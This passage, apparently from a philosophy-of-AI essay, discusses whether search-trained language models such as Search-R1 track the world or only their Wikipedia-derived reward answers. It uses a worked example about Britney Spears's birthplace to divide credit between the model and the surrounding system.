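Ordinary retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a model is trained to search, its queries determine what evidence it receives, the evidence affects its answer, and the answer's success changes the weights that produce later queries. In 2022, Shanahan imagined a similar system that makes guesses about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then trains its language model not to repeat the false ones. He thought that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for such a system.

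The labels used for the Bathys models come close to the ability he requires. They mark a search as faulty if it settles too early on a plausible answer that later evidence rules out, and Chen and colleagues wanted the model to revise its candidates when new evidence contradicts them. Training of this kind selects the weights for responding to evidence, which makes it harder to maintain that only the whole system has that ability and that the model inside it merely predicts a sequence.

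But the reward in Search-R1 depends on a recorded answer, not directly on the world, and both sets of training questions were built from Wikipedia, which the model also searches. If Wikipedia gave the wrong birthplace for a singer, the recorded answer would probably be wrong too, and the model would earn its reward by repeating the mistake. A model that tracks the world would score almost the same as one that tracks Wikipedia. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, some of the trained model's internal states could be about singers and cities, but others might only be about what Wikipedia contains.

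Training on the live web does not by itself reward an agent for finding up-to-date information. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on a saved snapshot of the web and uses live search only afterwards. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes training on the live web, where the agent can encounter pages that changed during training. But if the reward still depends on an answer written in advance, a newer page can help the agent earn the reward only if it agrees with that answer.

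Forecasting is a better test of contact with the world, because no page can contain the outcome yet. In a test called FutureX, agents forecast events in areas such as politics and finance. Chen and colleagues' larger model came first in one weekly ranking in August 2026. The ranking is weak evidence about which model is best, because it covered only 46 events and the competitors used different software, but each forecast was still judged by what happened. The forecasts didn't change the model's weights, though a developer could use such outcomes as rewards.

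### One question in four set-ups

One of Jin and colleagues' example questions is in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The singer is Britney Spears, and the answer is McComb, Mississippi.

A base model might respond with more quiz questions, as GPT-3 responded to the request about the moon landing with more requests. Jin and colleagues excluded base models from their comparison of untrained set-ups because those models failed to follow the instructions. A base model that did this would deserve credit for a plausible continuation, and the system for little beyond running the loop that samples the tokens, but neither would have obtained any information about Spears.

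Without search, the version trained by reward on its own reasoning wrote "The singer is Beyoncé, who was born in Houston, Texas" and gave Houston as its answer. The model is responsible both for what it did well, treating the prompt as a question and working in two steps, and for choosing the wrong singer. Unlike the base model's quiz questions, "Houston" is a mistake by the standard that training established.

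Suppose the software searches once and gives a tuned model the page about the fragrance. The passage in Jin and colleagues' example names Spears but not her birthplace. If the model still answers "McComb", the system supplied the singer's name, but the town came from the model's parametric memory. A citation to the page would therefore support only the singer's identity.

The trained searcher looked up the fragrance, found Spears's name, and then searched for her birthplace, so its second query depended on the result of the first. Jin and colleagues also report a third search, for the location of McComb, which they interpret as the model checking its conclusion. But the model had just written in its working text that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then that it needed to find out which city and state that is. This looks more like confusion, or a habit of searching that the reward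 had encouraged, than a deliberate check.

| Set-up | Credit to the model | Credit to the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A plausible continuation | Sampling the tokens |
| Tuned model | An attempt at an answer, and the wrong singer | Sampling the tokens |
| Tuned model with one page | Using the page, and recalling the birthplace | Finding the page that names the singer |
| Trained searcher | Writing each query in the light of earlier results | Supplying the singer and the birthplace, and keeping the transcript |

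Changing one part of the trained searcher at a time shows why the credit is divided this way. If an untrained model replaced the trained one, the search engine would probably receive worse queries. If the store were empty, the trained model could still write good queries, but the search would return nothing. And if someone changed Spears's birthplace to Houston on every page in the store, the trained searcher might well answer "Houston" even after searching well.
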